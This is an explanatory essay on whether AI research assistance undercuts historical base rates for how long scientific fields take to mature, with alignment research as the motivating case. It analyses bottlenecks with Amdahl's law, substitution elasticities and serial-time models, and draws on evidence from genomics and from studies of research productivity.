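# Does AI research assistance invalidate historical base rates for how long sciences take to mature?

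## What is the historical base rate, and what would invalidate it?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. The field is young, and nobody knows how long it will take to produce methods that engineers can rely on. One way to guess is to ask how long other sciences took. Forecasters call such a figure a base rate. It measures how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases, and they use it as the starting point of a forecast. A surgeon who tells a patient that most people recover in six weeks is using a base rate, and will then adjust it for the patient's age and health. The base rate for alignment research may need adjusting because its researchers can use AI systems to write code, search the literature and run experiments, which researchers in earlier sciences could not.

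### The 30-to-40-year claim

The best-known figure in this argument is an informal estimate from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who wrote that major new fields that demand hard thinking usually need at least 30 to 40 years to become "normal science". Alignment was then perhaps 10 to 15 years old, and the commenter could think of no group that had ever managed to speed a field up. The commenter appears to be Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology who writes often on that forum. The commenter was agreeing with a 2023 essay, "AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack", by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Soares argued that adding talented people to alignment research does little to speed it up, because each of them sets off in a new direction.

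The commenter gave a social explanation. A field's founders have such striking ideas that they attract the young talent, who spend their early careers adding details to the founders' models. Only after 20 or 30 years does a younger generation work out serious criticisms of the founders, or find common ground between founders who had gone separate ways. On this account, the pace of researchers' careers determines how fast a field matures, so hiring more people would not speed it up, and neither, on the face of it, would giving them better software.

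The figure of 30 to 40 years is one commenter's estimate. The commenter listed no fields and gave no dates for when any of them began or matured. The commenter also wrote that the field needed "another 25-35 years", but a field that takes 30 to 40 years to mature and is already 10 to 15 years old has 15 to 30 years to go. Counted from 2023, the commenter's range puts maturity between 2048 and 2058, while the corrected range puts it between 2038 and 2053. The estimate may still be roughly right, but it needs better evidence than the commenter gave, and some is available.

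### What a mature field is

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn used his phrase "normal science" for the everyday work of a field whose members share a paradigm, an achievement that nearly all of them accept and build on. One function of a paradigm is to supply scientists with puzzles to solve, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. Kuhn took the arrival of a paradigm as a sign that a field had matured.

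Electricity before Benjamin Franklin is Kuhn's example of a field without a paradigm. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. Some experimenters started from attraction and explained repulsion away as mechanical rebound. Others started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid. Most read one another's work, but they had no common starting point, and they overlooked effects they could easily see. Hardly any early accounts mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce did not look electrical. After Franklin's theory won, electricians could stop arguing about fundamentals, build special equipment and study a single effect in detail.

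A mature field has shared methods, shared standards of evidence and results that others can build on. Kuhn gives no typical time for reaching that state, and the cases in the book vary widely. Competing schools divided the study of light from antiquity until the end of the seventeenth century. Kuhn also set aside fields such as biochemistry, which grew out of already mature specialties.

Part of alignment research may fall under that exception. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network does what it does by studying its internal parts. Researchers often call it pre-paradigmatic. Sharkey (2025) disagreed in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, arguing that it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of explaining thought with networks of simple units. If so, around 2010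 is the wrong starting date for measuring how long this part of alignment research takes to mature. But a borrowed paradigm does not guarantee solid results. Sharkey conceded that computational neuroscience has not itself made a great deal of progress, and judged that interpretability had entered a crisis by 2025, with researchers still lacking a satisfactory definition of a "feature", their basic unit of analysis.

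### What the measurements show

The nearest thing to a measured base rate comes from Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who reviewed the histories of ten academic fields, including fusion power, quantum computing and AI, that each set out to develop a technology. For each field they chose an origin year, when somebody first deliberately explored the technology, and an establishment year, when the field became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders.

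Eight of the ten fields matured, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, a median of 18. Atomically precise manufacturing and a research programme on reversing ageing had not matured, though one had been going for 31 years and the other for 40.

The study neither confirms nor refutes the 30-to-40-year figure, which remains a reasonable guess. Seven of the eight successes took less than 30 years, but the study measures when a field became self-sustaining, which requires much less than becoming mature. By this measure AI succeeded in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College brought the first AI researchers together, though it was not yet a mature science. Quantum computing succeeded in 1996, when physicists had only recently built a first quantum logic gate. If fields typically need 18 years to secure their funding and staff, it is quite plausible that they need another decade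 or two to produce dependable shared results.

The data are also thin. Snodin and Kinniment worked mostly from Wikipedia and web searches, usually spending 10 to 20 hours on a field, and used their own judgement to decide the year each field became established. They favoured large fields, which may be slow to mature. Snodin advises readers to start by treating the results as facts about these ten fields only.

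The spread matters as much as the median. The slowest of the eight fields (lab-grown meat) took more than twelve times as long as the fastest (genetic circuits). A field that AI had made two or three times as fast would still fall well within that range, so a single field, fast or slow, could not show whether AI had broken the historical pattern.

The commenter's remark that nobody has ever hurried a field is the weakest part of the claim, at least if growth counts. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, studied deliberate attempts to build young fields and concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and research centres, "often work". Bioethics is the case Muehlhauser studied most closely. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. Charitable foundations had by then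 helped set up the field's first two major institutes, and they kept funding its growth. By 1984, 84 percent of medical schools required one.

That is fast, but courses and institutes are signs of a field's size and standing, and bioethicists could gain both without agreeing on much. Muehlhauser also thought that the funders "got lucky", because American doctors' organisations had largely abandoned the subject and left it open to newcomers. The case shows that money can speed up a field's growth. It is still unclear whether anything can speed up the slow process of criticising the founders.

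### What the years went on

All these durations are totals, so we can't tell from them what AI could have shortened unless we also know what held the field up. A bottleneck is the part of a process that limits the pace of the whole, and four kinds recur in the history of science.

A lack of instruments can slow a field, because a researcher may have a good idea but no way to make or see what it describes. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment describe how Ned Seeman worked on building structures out of DNA for 20 years before the tools for making and analysing them were good enough to bring in other groups.

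Experiments take time because cells and animals respond at their own pace and most attempts fail. Research on RNA vaccines stalled in the mid-1990s over deadly side effects in animals, and two scientists took around a decade to solve the problem.

Sometimes a field lacks a conceptual insight that no amount of routine work can replace. Quantum computing was a niche interest until 1994, when Peter Shor discovered an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break widely used codes. His discovery drew scientists and governments into the field.

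Researchers also have to agree. Kuhn points out that Newton's physics took more than half a century after publication to win general acceptance, and the delay was longest on the European continent.

Real cases don't fit this division neatly. The RNA researchers lacked funding as well as answers, because funders had come to see the subject as a dead end. Snodin and Kinniment also call their short histories speculative. The division is still useful because it shows what the 30-to-40-year claim depends on. The commenter attributed the whole delay to the time it took to reach agreement. If that is correct, AI that made every experiment twice as fast would barely shorten the 30 to 40 years, but it would shorten them considerably if instruments and experiments caused most of the delay.

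Miller has since doubted that AI can speed up experiments either, at least in medicine. In a March 2026 post, Miller denied that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would "magically" cure all diseases, arguing in part that nobody can rush a trial whose results take years to appear in human bodies.

### Three ways the base rate could fail

AI research assistance means any use of AI in research, from a tool that helps a scientist to agents that run whole projects. Some alignment researchers' plans depend on it. The forum post *PSA* describes many people who work on aligning present models so that those models can help align later ones, and who hope this will keep working up to superintelligence. A forecast based on sciences that matured without AI looks to them like the wrong one to use. They could be right in three different ways.

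AI could shorten the wait by a factor that somebody can estimate. The speedup for a piece of work is the old time divided by the new time. Call the progress that a field made in one calendar year, before AI assistance mattered, a research-year. Suppose that alignment research has 20 research-years to go and that AI makes the whole field four times as fast. The wait is then

20 research-years ÷ 4 = 5 calendar years.

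A forecaster in this position still needs the historical record, because the 20 comes from it. The base rate must be corrected for the speedup, which is hard to measure for a whole field because most studies time a single task.

AI could instead change which bottleneck limits progress, and then no such correction would work. Imagine a science that used to spend most of its time waiting for experiments. AI makes the experiments quick, and the remaining delay comes from researchers who cannot agree on what the results mean. The old totals are little help in estimating that delay, because past researchers did much of their arguing while they waited for the next result, so nobody recorded how long the arguing would have taken alone. Dividing 30 years by four, or by any other number, would have no basis. The forecaster would have to estimate each bottleneck separately.

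The last possibility is that the base rate of 30 to 40 years is accurate but irrelevant. Alignment research needs to mature before capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems do more or do it more cheaply, produces systems that may be dangerous if they are not aligned. Both fields can use AI assistance, so a forecaster could correctly predict that alignment research will mature in ten years instead of thirty and still not know whether that is soon enough.

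Alignment and capabilities research may also be hard to separate. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* warns that most research that helps people direct AI systems probably also helps them build more capable ones. On this view, a real science of AI would make AI systems more powerful long before it solved alignment. Nobody has measured this, but if the prediction is even partly true, progress in alignment research also shortens the time left to finish it. Given the race between the two fields, Miller concludes, "If we can't speed up alignment work, we have to slow down capabilities work."

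Whether the base rate still applies therefore depends on how much AI can shorten the time a science needs to mature, given what that time was spent on in the past. It also depends on whether AI helps capabilities research as much as it helps alignment research.

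## How much does speeding up part of research shorten the whole?

An AI system that makes a laboratory's experiments ten times as fast will speed up its research as a whole by less than that, because experiments take only part of the time. Similarly, adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can be split among them. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup from how much faster each part becomes and the share of the original time it took, and the same calculation applies to a research field.

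Suppose that a field took T years to mature and that bottleneck i accounted for a share pᵢ of that time. The shares add up to 1. If AI makes the work at bottleneck i go sᵢ times as fast, work that used to take pᵢT years now takes pᵢT ÷ sᵢ years. Adding these up over all the bottlenecks (the sign Σ means "the sum of") gives the new total, and the speedup is the old total divided by the new one:

speedup = T ÷ Σ(pᵢT / sᵢ) = 1 ÷ Σ(pᵢ / sᵢ)

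The total time T cancels, so the overall speedup depends only on each part's share of that time and how much AI speeds that part up. If AI doesn't speed up one bottleneck, that bottleneck's share limits the overall speedup. A field that spent a quarter of its time on that bottleneck can go at most four times as fast, however good AI becomes at everything else.

### An invented example

Take a field that needed 35 years to mature. It spent 20 percent of them waiting for instruments, 30 percent on experiments, 25 percent waiting for a conceptual insight and 25 percent reaching agreement. AI now makes the work on instruments twice as fast, experiments ten times as fast and insight three times as fast, and does nothing for agreement. All these numbers are invented. The new total is

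7 ÷ 2 + 10.5 ÷ 10 + 8.75 ÷ 3 + 8.75 ÷ 1 ≈ 16.2 years,

a speedup of about 2.2. More than half of what remains is the 8.75 years of reaching agreement, and those years would remain even if AI made the other three instant. Better AI for experiments would hardly help any more. Making them a hundred times as fast instead of ten would save less than a year, while making agreement just 25 percent faster would save 1.75 years.

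The answer depends heavily on what share of the time each part of the research took. The table holds the AI's four speedups fixed and varies only how the field had spent its 35 years.

| Instruments / experiments / insight / agreement (% of time) | New total | Speedup | Total if the first three were instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 30 / 25 / 25 | 16.2 years | 2.2 | 8.75 years |
| 20 / 60 / 15 / 5 | 9.1 years | 3.8 | 1.75 years |
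| 10 / 20 / 10 / 60 | 24.6 years | 1.4 | 21 years |

On the forum commenter's account, agreement's share is 100 percent and the field still takes 35 years.

Nobody has measured these shares for past fields. The closest figures come from single projects. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a paper on using AI to make computer systems run faster, includes a survey of 31 PhD students. They spent 21.5 percent of their time designing algorithms and 20.1 percent evaluating them. The paper's method automates these two stages. If AI made both instant, Amdahl's law implies that the students' research would go only 1.7 times as fast.

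Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, use a version of the law that separates out the time fixed by biology, such as how long a tumour takes to grow. Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of thinking and writing, nine months of laboratory work and three months of unavoidable waiting. They assume a future AI that makes the thinking and writing 100 times as fast and the laboratory work 25 times as fast. The project then takes 3.6 months, and the share spent waiting rises from 8 percent to 83 percent.

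A field's time to mature also includes the years after a project's paper comes out, when other researchers test the result, dispute it and build on it. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers a related question, about what would hold AI back. All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

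The only estimates for whole fields are guesses. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy supposes that AI could address perhaps 90 percent of what holds back pure mathematics but only 30 percent of what holds back commercial aviation, where manufacturers must build prototypes and persuade regulators. On those figures, AI could speed up mathematics by a factor of at most about 10 and aviation by at most about 1.4. Duraisamy presents the split as a way to think about the problem and admits that the bottlenecks are not really separate.

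### What the law leaves out

Applying Amdahl's law to a field assumes that each stage of research starts when the last one ends. Real stages overlap, which makes forecasts based on the law too optimistic. Suppose researchers spent ten years on experiments and argued about the results during eight of those years. If AI cut the experiments to one year, the law would predict a saving of nine years. But if the arguing still took eight years, the saving would be at most two.

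Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep dividing their effort as before, which makes it too pessimistic. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker with a fixed amount of time who spends it on the remaining tasks once a machine takes over the others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) calculates how much the same shift could matter for a research budget. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that used to take a third of the money. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5. The laboratory can now move the freed third to the remaining tasks, which get 50% more money and go 1.5 times as fast. The total speedup is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

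Moving resources to the slow part of research only helps if money or effort can speed it up. A laboratory with spare funds can hire more technicians, but it can't make a field's founders change their minds sooner. In the invented example, moving people from running experiments to building agreement might achieve nothing.

AI may also remove a stage of research instead of speeding it up. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals. That would eliminate both the months of waiting for the animals and the work of keeping them. Hebenstreit and colleagues left such changes out because they are hard to predict, so the three fixed months in their example are partly an assumption.

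A similar gain can come from joining stages together. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can either help a person with one step or carry out several neighbouring steps by itself. In their model, productivity does not rise in proportion to the quality of the AI. A forecaster who measured AI's help with each step separately could therefore miss a large jump in productivity when AI takes over several steps together.

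New tools can also create work. Jones notes that they may require new human tasks, and a field that produces ten times as many results has ten times as many to check. Past data on how research work was divided among tasks would not include this added work.

### Can more thinking make up for fewer experiments?

Economists describe bottlenecks more generally using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity between thinking and experiments is high if researchers can replace a missing experiment with a calculation, and close to zero if they can only wait for the experiment.

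The usual formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Let C be the amount of cognitive work in a field and P the amount of physical work, both set to 1 before AI arrives. Let a be the weight of cognitive work and σ the elasticity. Research effort R is then

R = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same function for AI research, with computing power in place of physical work. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits progress. When σ is ½, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 1 ÷ (a/C + (1 − a)/P), which is Amdahl's law. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches C^a × P^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas function.

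The estimated speedup depends heavily on whether the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is ½ or 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes an elasticity of 1 and gives cognitive work a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of spending on research and development. If AI multiplies cognitive work by a thousand and physical work stays the same, research effort rises by a factor of 1,000^0.7 ≈ 126. With the same weight and an elasticity of ½, which corresponds to Amdahl's law, it rises by a factor of 3.3, and more cognitive work alone could not raise that factor above 3⅓.

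*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) also sets no fixed ceiling on the gain from speeding up one part of research. It splits science into four stages (asking questions, having ideas, designing candidates and testing them) and multiplies their productivities together. Doubling the productivity of any one stage therefore doubles overall productivity, even if the other three never improve. A weak stage still lowers overall productivity, but does not cap it.

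The evidence slightly favours something closer to Amdahl's law. Jones reports estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields in which the inputs to research were always complements in this sense, with a typical elasticity of about ½. Those estimates come from differences between the people on a team, so they are informative about a strong researcher working with a weak one, but much less so about AI analysing data from a slow experiment. The elasticity may also rise with time, as Amodei's animal example suggests, because given a few years researchers can find ways around an obstacle that would stop them in the short run.

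### Serial time

For some work, it matters a great deal whether AI speeds up a stage by thinking faster or by adding more workers. Extra workers cannot shorten serial time, which is the time taken by steps that each need the result of the one before.

Soares, whose essay the forum commenter was answering, gave a simple model of this in an earlier post, *a note about differential technological development*. Suppose that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into separate pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks that nobody can finish in less than 25 years each. Soares treats 26 years as enough for everything, which implies that the four chunks can be worked on at the same time. If artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is 26 years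 away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year chunks, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

With a million AI copies that think at human speed, the project would finish no sooner than with 184 people. The parallel work would still take five years, because each piece takes that long, and the serial chunks would still take 25.

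If an AI thinks ten times as fast as a person, a 25-year chunk that consists purely of thought takes 2.5 years. If half of the chunk goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, it takes 12.5 + 1.25 = 13.75 years. Better thinking can also help by reducing the number of steps. If two in every five steps are wrong turns, a researcher who avoids them finishes a 25-year chunk in 15 years without thinking any faster.

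*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) makes much the same distinction for AI research. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but only a technical advance such as faster chips speeds up the chain of calculations inside each one. Copies of an AI model also tend to repeat one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that doubling parallel research less than doubles the rate of progress. Trammell adds that copies share the same biases, and suggests that two physicists as different as Einstein and Bohr may have developed quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Trammell thinks researchers have barely studied how far research can be usefully divided.

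Soares's numbers are made up, and readers of the post disputed what they represent. One objected that all the examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, whereas engineers can divide their work and did so very effectively in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to solve it, even in principle. A third thought that a practical craft of alignment might be good enough for AI at around human level, which could then help with the rest. If so, the serial chunks could be much shorter than 25 years, or people might not have to finish them alone.

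The model is also hard to apply to AI because Soares measures the chunks in human years. Part of the argument for their length is the forum commenter's point that a field may have to wait for a new generation. AI systems do not need 25 years to grow up and train, though a new one might repeat what it learned from the old literature instead of bringing a fresh view. The model is a strong argument against relying on more workers, but a much weaker one against relying on faster or better ones.

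### The tenfold ceiling

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, combines serial time with Amdahl's law to estimate how much AI could speed up science as a whole. Liang divides a task into many small decisions. An AI agent can handle the routine ones by predicting what the person in charge would want, but a human has to make the novel ones. In this model, AI cannot speed up the novel share, which therefore limits the overall speedup. If roughly 90 percent of scientific labour is routine and 10 percent is insight, with each insight depending on the one before, the maximum speedup is 1 ÷ 0.1, or tenfold.

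Liang gives no source for the 10 percent, and the result is very sensitive to it. The maximum speedup is 20-fold if insight is 5 percent of the work and 4-fold if it is 25 percent. Science would also reach the tenfold maximum only if the routine work took no time. With the tenfold speedup of routine work that Liang calls plausible, the total speedup is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/10), or about 5.3.

A more serious problem is that the 10 percent is a share of labour, while Amdahl's law uses a share of elapsed time. The two can differ widely. In Soares's model, the serial chunks are also exactly 10 percent of the labour, 100 person-years out of 1,000. But with enough people, the parallel work is finished long before the serial work, which takes the full 25 years, so making the other 90 percent instant would save no time. A field with the same split of labour but very few researchers would gain much more,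 because the routine work would be holding them up.

The ceiling is also not permanent. Liang accepts that an AI system thinking a hundred times as fast as a human could fit a year of serial insight into a few days, and that the novel share of the work shrinks as AI systems learn to handle decisions that once needed a person. The ceiling applies to AI that does only the routine work, however many copies there are, but not to AI that can have the insights itself.

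Liang presents the tenfold figure as an explanation of a well-known forecast by Amodei, who guessed that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei reaches the same figure as Liang by different reasoning. He thinks AI will help most with insight. In his view, most progress in biology follows from a handful of discoveries that researchers could often have made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei does not predict a hundredfold speedup because experiments and new equipment take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

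Amodei's limit also differs in kind from the one in Amdahl's law. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year. Amdahl's law doesn't readily explain this difference, since both are speedups of a hundred times or more. A fixed delay of a few years would explain it, if AI can pursue a huge number of projects at once during that delay.

The base rate depends more on how long each project takes than on how many projects there are. Amodei's forecast adds up progress across all of biology, so it could come true without any one field maturing ten times as fast. Suppose AI systems started ten new fields at once, where human scientists could have staffed only one, and each field still took 35 years to mature. Biology would gain 350 research-years of progress in 35 calendar years, a tenfold speedup, but the base rate for a single field would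 still be 35 years.

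## Did earlier research tools shorten the time fields took to mature?

Researchers had powerful tools before AI. Computers took over calculations that whole offices of people used to do by hand, the internet replaced many trips to the library, and sequencing machines made it cheap to read DNA. Many fields of the past 70 years had such tools and still took decades to mature. A base rate drawn from those fields already includes the effect of good tools, so a forecaster who shortens it because AI is a good tool counts that effect twice. For fields to mature faster than this base rate, AI would have to do something that earlier tools did not.

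This argument has a gap, because nobody knows how long those fields would have taken to mature without computers. Computers may have sped up tasks that were never the bottleneck, or they may have helped a great deal while the remaining problems grew harder about as fast. In the second case, a large enough improvement from AI could more than offset the growing difficulty, but in the first, AI would help only if it sped up the tasks that limit progress.

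### The falling cost of reading a genome

Genomics, the study of an organism's complete DNA, is a good test because its main tool, DNA sequencing, improved so much. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA for the first time, took about 13 years and finished in 2003. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, estimates that the first sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. By 2006 laboratories could produce a good draft for about $14 million. They began switching to a new generation of machines in 2008, and by late 2015 a draft cost less than $1,500.

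DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* gives the institute's full series, in which the cost per genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in 2022, a factor of roughly 190,000 in 21 years. If the cost had halved every two years, the usual pace of progress in computer chips, it would have fallen by a factor of about 1,400.

Medicine advanced more slowly. When scientists announced the first draft of the human genome in 2000, President Bill Clinton predicted a revolution in the treatment of most human diseases. *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* (Sturdy, 2025) traces what followed in Britain. Researchers expected to find the genes behind common illnesses through genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of patients with that of healthy people. In 2007 a British consortium studying seven common diseases reported 24 places in the genome linked to a higher risk,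 but each raised the risk so little that the results were almost useless for predicting who would fall ill. A second project used newer sequencing technology to look for rarer variants with larger effects, and reported in 2015 that there were few. By then the British government had turned its attention to cancer and rare diseases. Sturdy concludes that, after 25 years, most benefits to patients have been modest or have reached only small groups.

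*Twenty years of genome-wide association studies* (Huang, McLean and Franke, 2025) cites a 2023 count of 40 genetic findings that had led to new approved drugs. Only four concerned common diseases, and not all four began with a genome-wide study.

Other figures are more favorable to genomics. According to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, about 60 percent of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had some support from human genetics. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* reports an estimate that choosing a target with such support could double a drug's chance of succeeding in clinical development. But the studies behind that estimate counted genetic evidence whether or not it had guided the drug's developers, so they do not show how many drugs genomics produced.

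Even the successes took a long time. In 2003 researchers linked mutations in a gene called PCSK9 to inherited high cholesterol, and in 2015 American regulators approved two drugs based on the discovery. *Neuronal Circuit-Based Computer Modeling as a Phenotypic Strategy for CNS R&D* calls those 12 years "amazingly short". Cheaper sequencing could do little to shorten them, since most of the work of developing a drug comes after researchers find the gene. It also doesn't make the results easier to understand, and NHGRI leaves the cost of interpreting them out of its price per genome.

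Some of the benefits may still be on their way, because sequencing became really cheap only between 2008 and 2015 and a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop. The results were also disappointing partly because common diseases turned out to depend on a great many variants with tiny effects, which better tools helped researchers discover sooner. Still, a 190,000-fold improvement in one task plainly did not improve the field by anything close to that factor, and nobody has measured even a tenfold improvement.

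### Are the problems getting harder?

The best-known evidence that problems get harder as tools improve comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress a given amount of research buys. They defined

research productivity = growth rate of a technology ÷ effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers is the field's research budget divided by the going wage for skilled workers, so it reflects spending on equipment as well as on people.

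"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year. That rate was roughly steady from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. The size of the fall depends on whose research spending is counted. It is a factor of 8 on the narrowest measure that covers the whole industry, and a factor of 352 for the chipmakers Intel and AMD alone.

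Bloom and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere. Research to improve corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept rising at about the same rate. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one.

Chips are an especially awkward case for anyone who expects better tools to speed up a field, because chip designers had better computers every year. Bloom and colleagues point out that useful ideas from outside the industry would show up as higher research productivity. So would better tools, at least if they improved faster than their cost rose. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold even with that help.

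There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, and each took about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. If AI had multiplied the industry's research effort by four once, the rising difficulty would have cancelled the gain after about ten doublings, and progress would have returned to its old pace. AI that kept improving could offset the rising difficulty for longer.

However, Moore's law describes an established technology, while a base rate for maturity concerns young ones. A new field may still have easy discoveries left to make. The study is much better evidence that a speedup can fade than that a new field must take 30 years to mature.

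Critics also dispute how research productivity should be measured. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort was about constant and yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to 150. Research productivity was therefore constant if measured in bushels, but Bloom and colleagues would count a decline, because growth slowed from 1.5 percent a year to 1 percent. Other critics object that progress consists mainly of inventing new kinds of technology, which measures of older technologies cannot capture. Clancy nevertheless finds broad agreement on the data, in which steady percentage growth has nearly always required more and more research.

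Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticise Bloom and colleagues for dividing each year's growth by the number of researchers in the same year, although research can take years to affect growth. The criticism is fair, but accounting for the delay may not change the result much. If research effort grows at a steady rate, effort ten years earlier was growing at that rate too, so dividing by the earlier figure would show research productivity falling just as fast.

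*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that firms now get more patents for a given amount of research, but that their growth has slowed after accounting for patenting. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which describes an earlier version of the study, adds that firms produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, where a breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. If this is right, the bottleneck is getting inventions into use, and tools that help researchers have more ideas would not remove it.

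### The production-progress paradox

In July 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* that better research tools could slow science down. They write that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by any available measure stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox.

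Their evidence includes the work of Bloom and colleagues and several attempts to measure scientific progress more directly. In one survey, scientists rated Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from recent decades about as important as earlier ones, although far more people now do research. Another study found that the share of papers that break with earlier work has been falling.

None of these measures is very good. The study of groundbreaking papers counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. By that test, AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, was not disruptive. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to faults in the data. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that each measure has flaws. They are more confident that progress has slowed relative to the money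 and people going into science than that it has slowed overall.

They suspect the large number of papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so much, so when more papers come out in a field, they fall back on work that is already famous, and a new idea has less chance of being noticed. Universities make this worse by rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish. On this account, making papers easier to write would not speed up a field, because the limit is how much scientists can read.

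AI could then widen the gap, because it makes papers easier to produce and lets scientists use methods they do not understand well enough to notice mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor had already found that errors in the use of machine learning affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. AI could also keep a bad theory in use by making its predictions more accurate, as astronomers did with the Earth-centred model of the universe when they added small circles to the paths of the planets.

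They also worry that AI will solve problems without anybody learning much from the solutions. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems in one branch of geometry that students stopped entering it, although plenty of interesting questions were left. He blamed this partly on writing up his results in a way few people could follow.

Some early evidence fits their account. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes research by James Evans and co-authors, who found that scientists who use AI publish more, are cited more and win promotion sooner, but that their work covers a narrower set of questions. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers in a large public archive contain no more figures, tables or theorems than before.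 Authors have produced more since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but mostly by working in larger teams.

### Why AI might be different

Someone who expects AI to break the pattern can accept nearly all of this history. A sequencing machine only reads DNA. A person still has to choose whose DNA to read, work out what the results mean and plan the next study, and cheaper sequencing gives that person more to do. Computers and the internet left the same work to people. However fast the tools became, research still depended on a limited number of trained people, and it takes years to train another.

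AI can take over the reasoning that connects one task to the next. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that propose hypotheses and analyse data, doing in hours what would usually take a research team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for a leading cause of blindness. If earlier fields were held back mainly by a shortage of people who could think about the results, then AI eases that shortage, which no earlier tool did.

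AI can also be copied. The semiconductor industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold, but a company with enough computing power could start 18 copies of an AI researcher in an afternoon. Copies often repeat one another's work, and they cannot shorten steps that must happen one after another, but no previous tool has added researchers. AI systems could also help fields cope with the large number of papers by reading everything published and picking out good work that people have overlooked.

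One reader objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders they criticise are talking about very different future systems.

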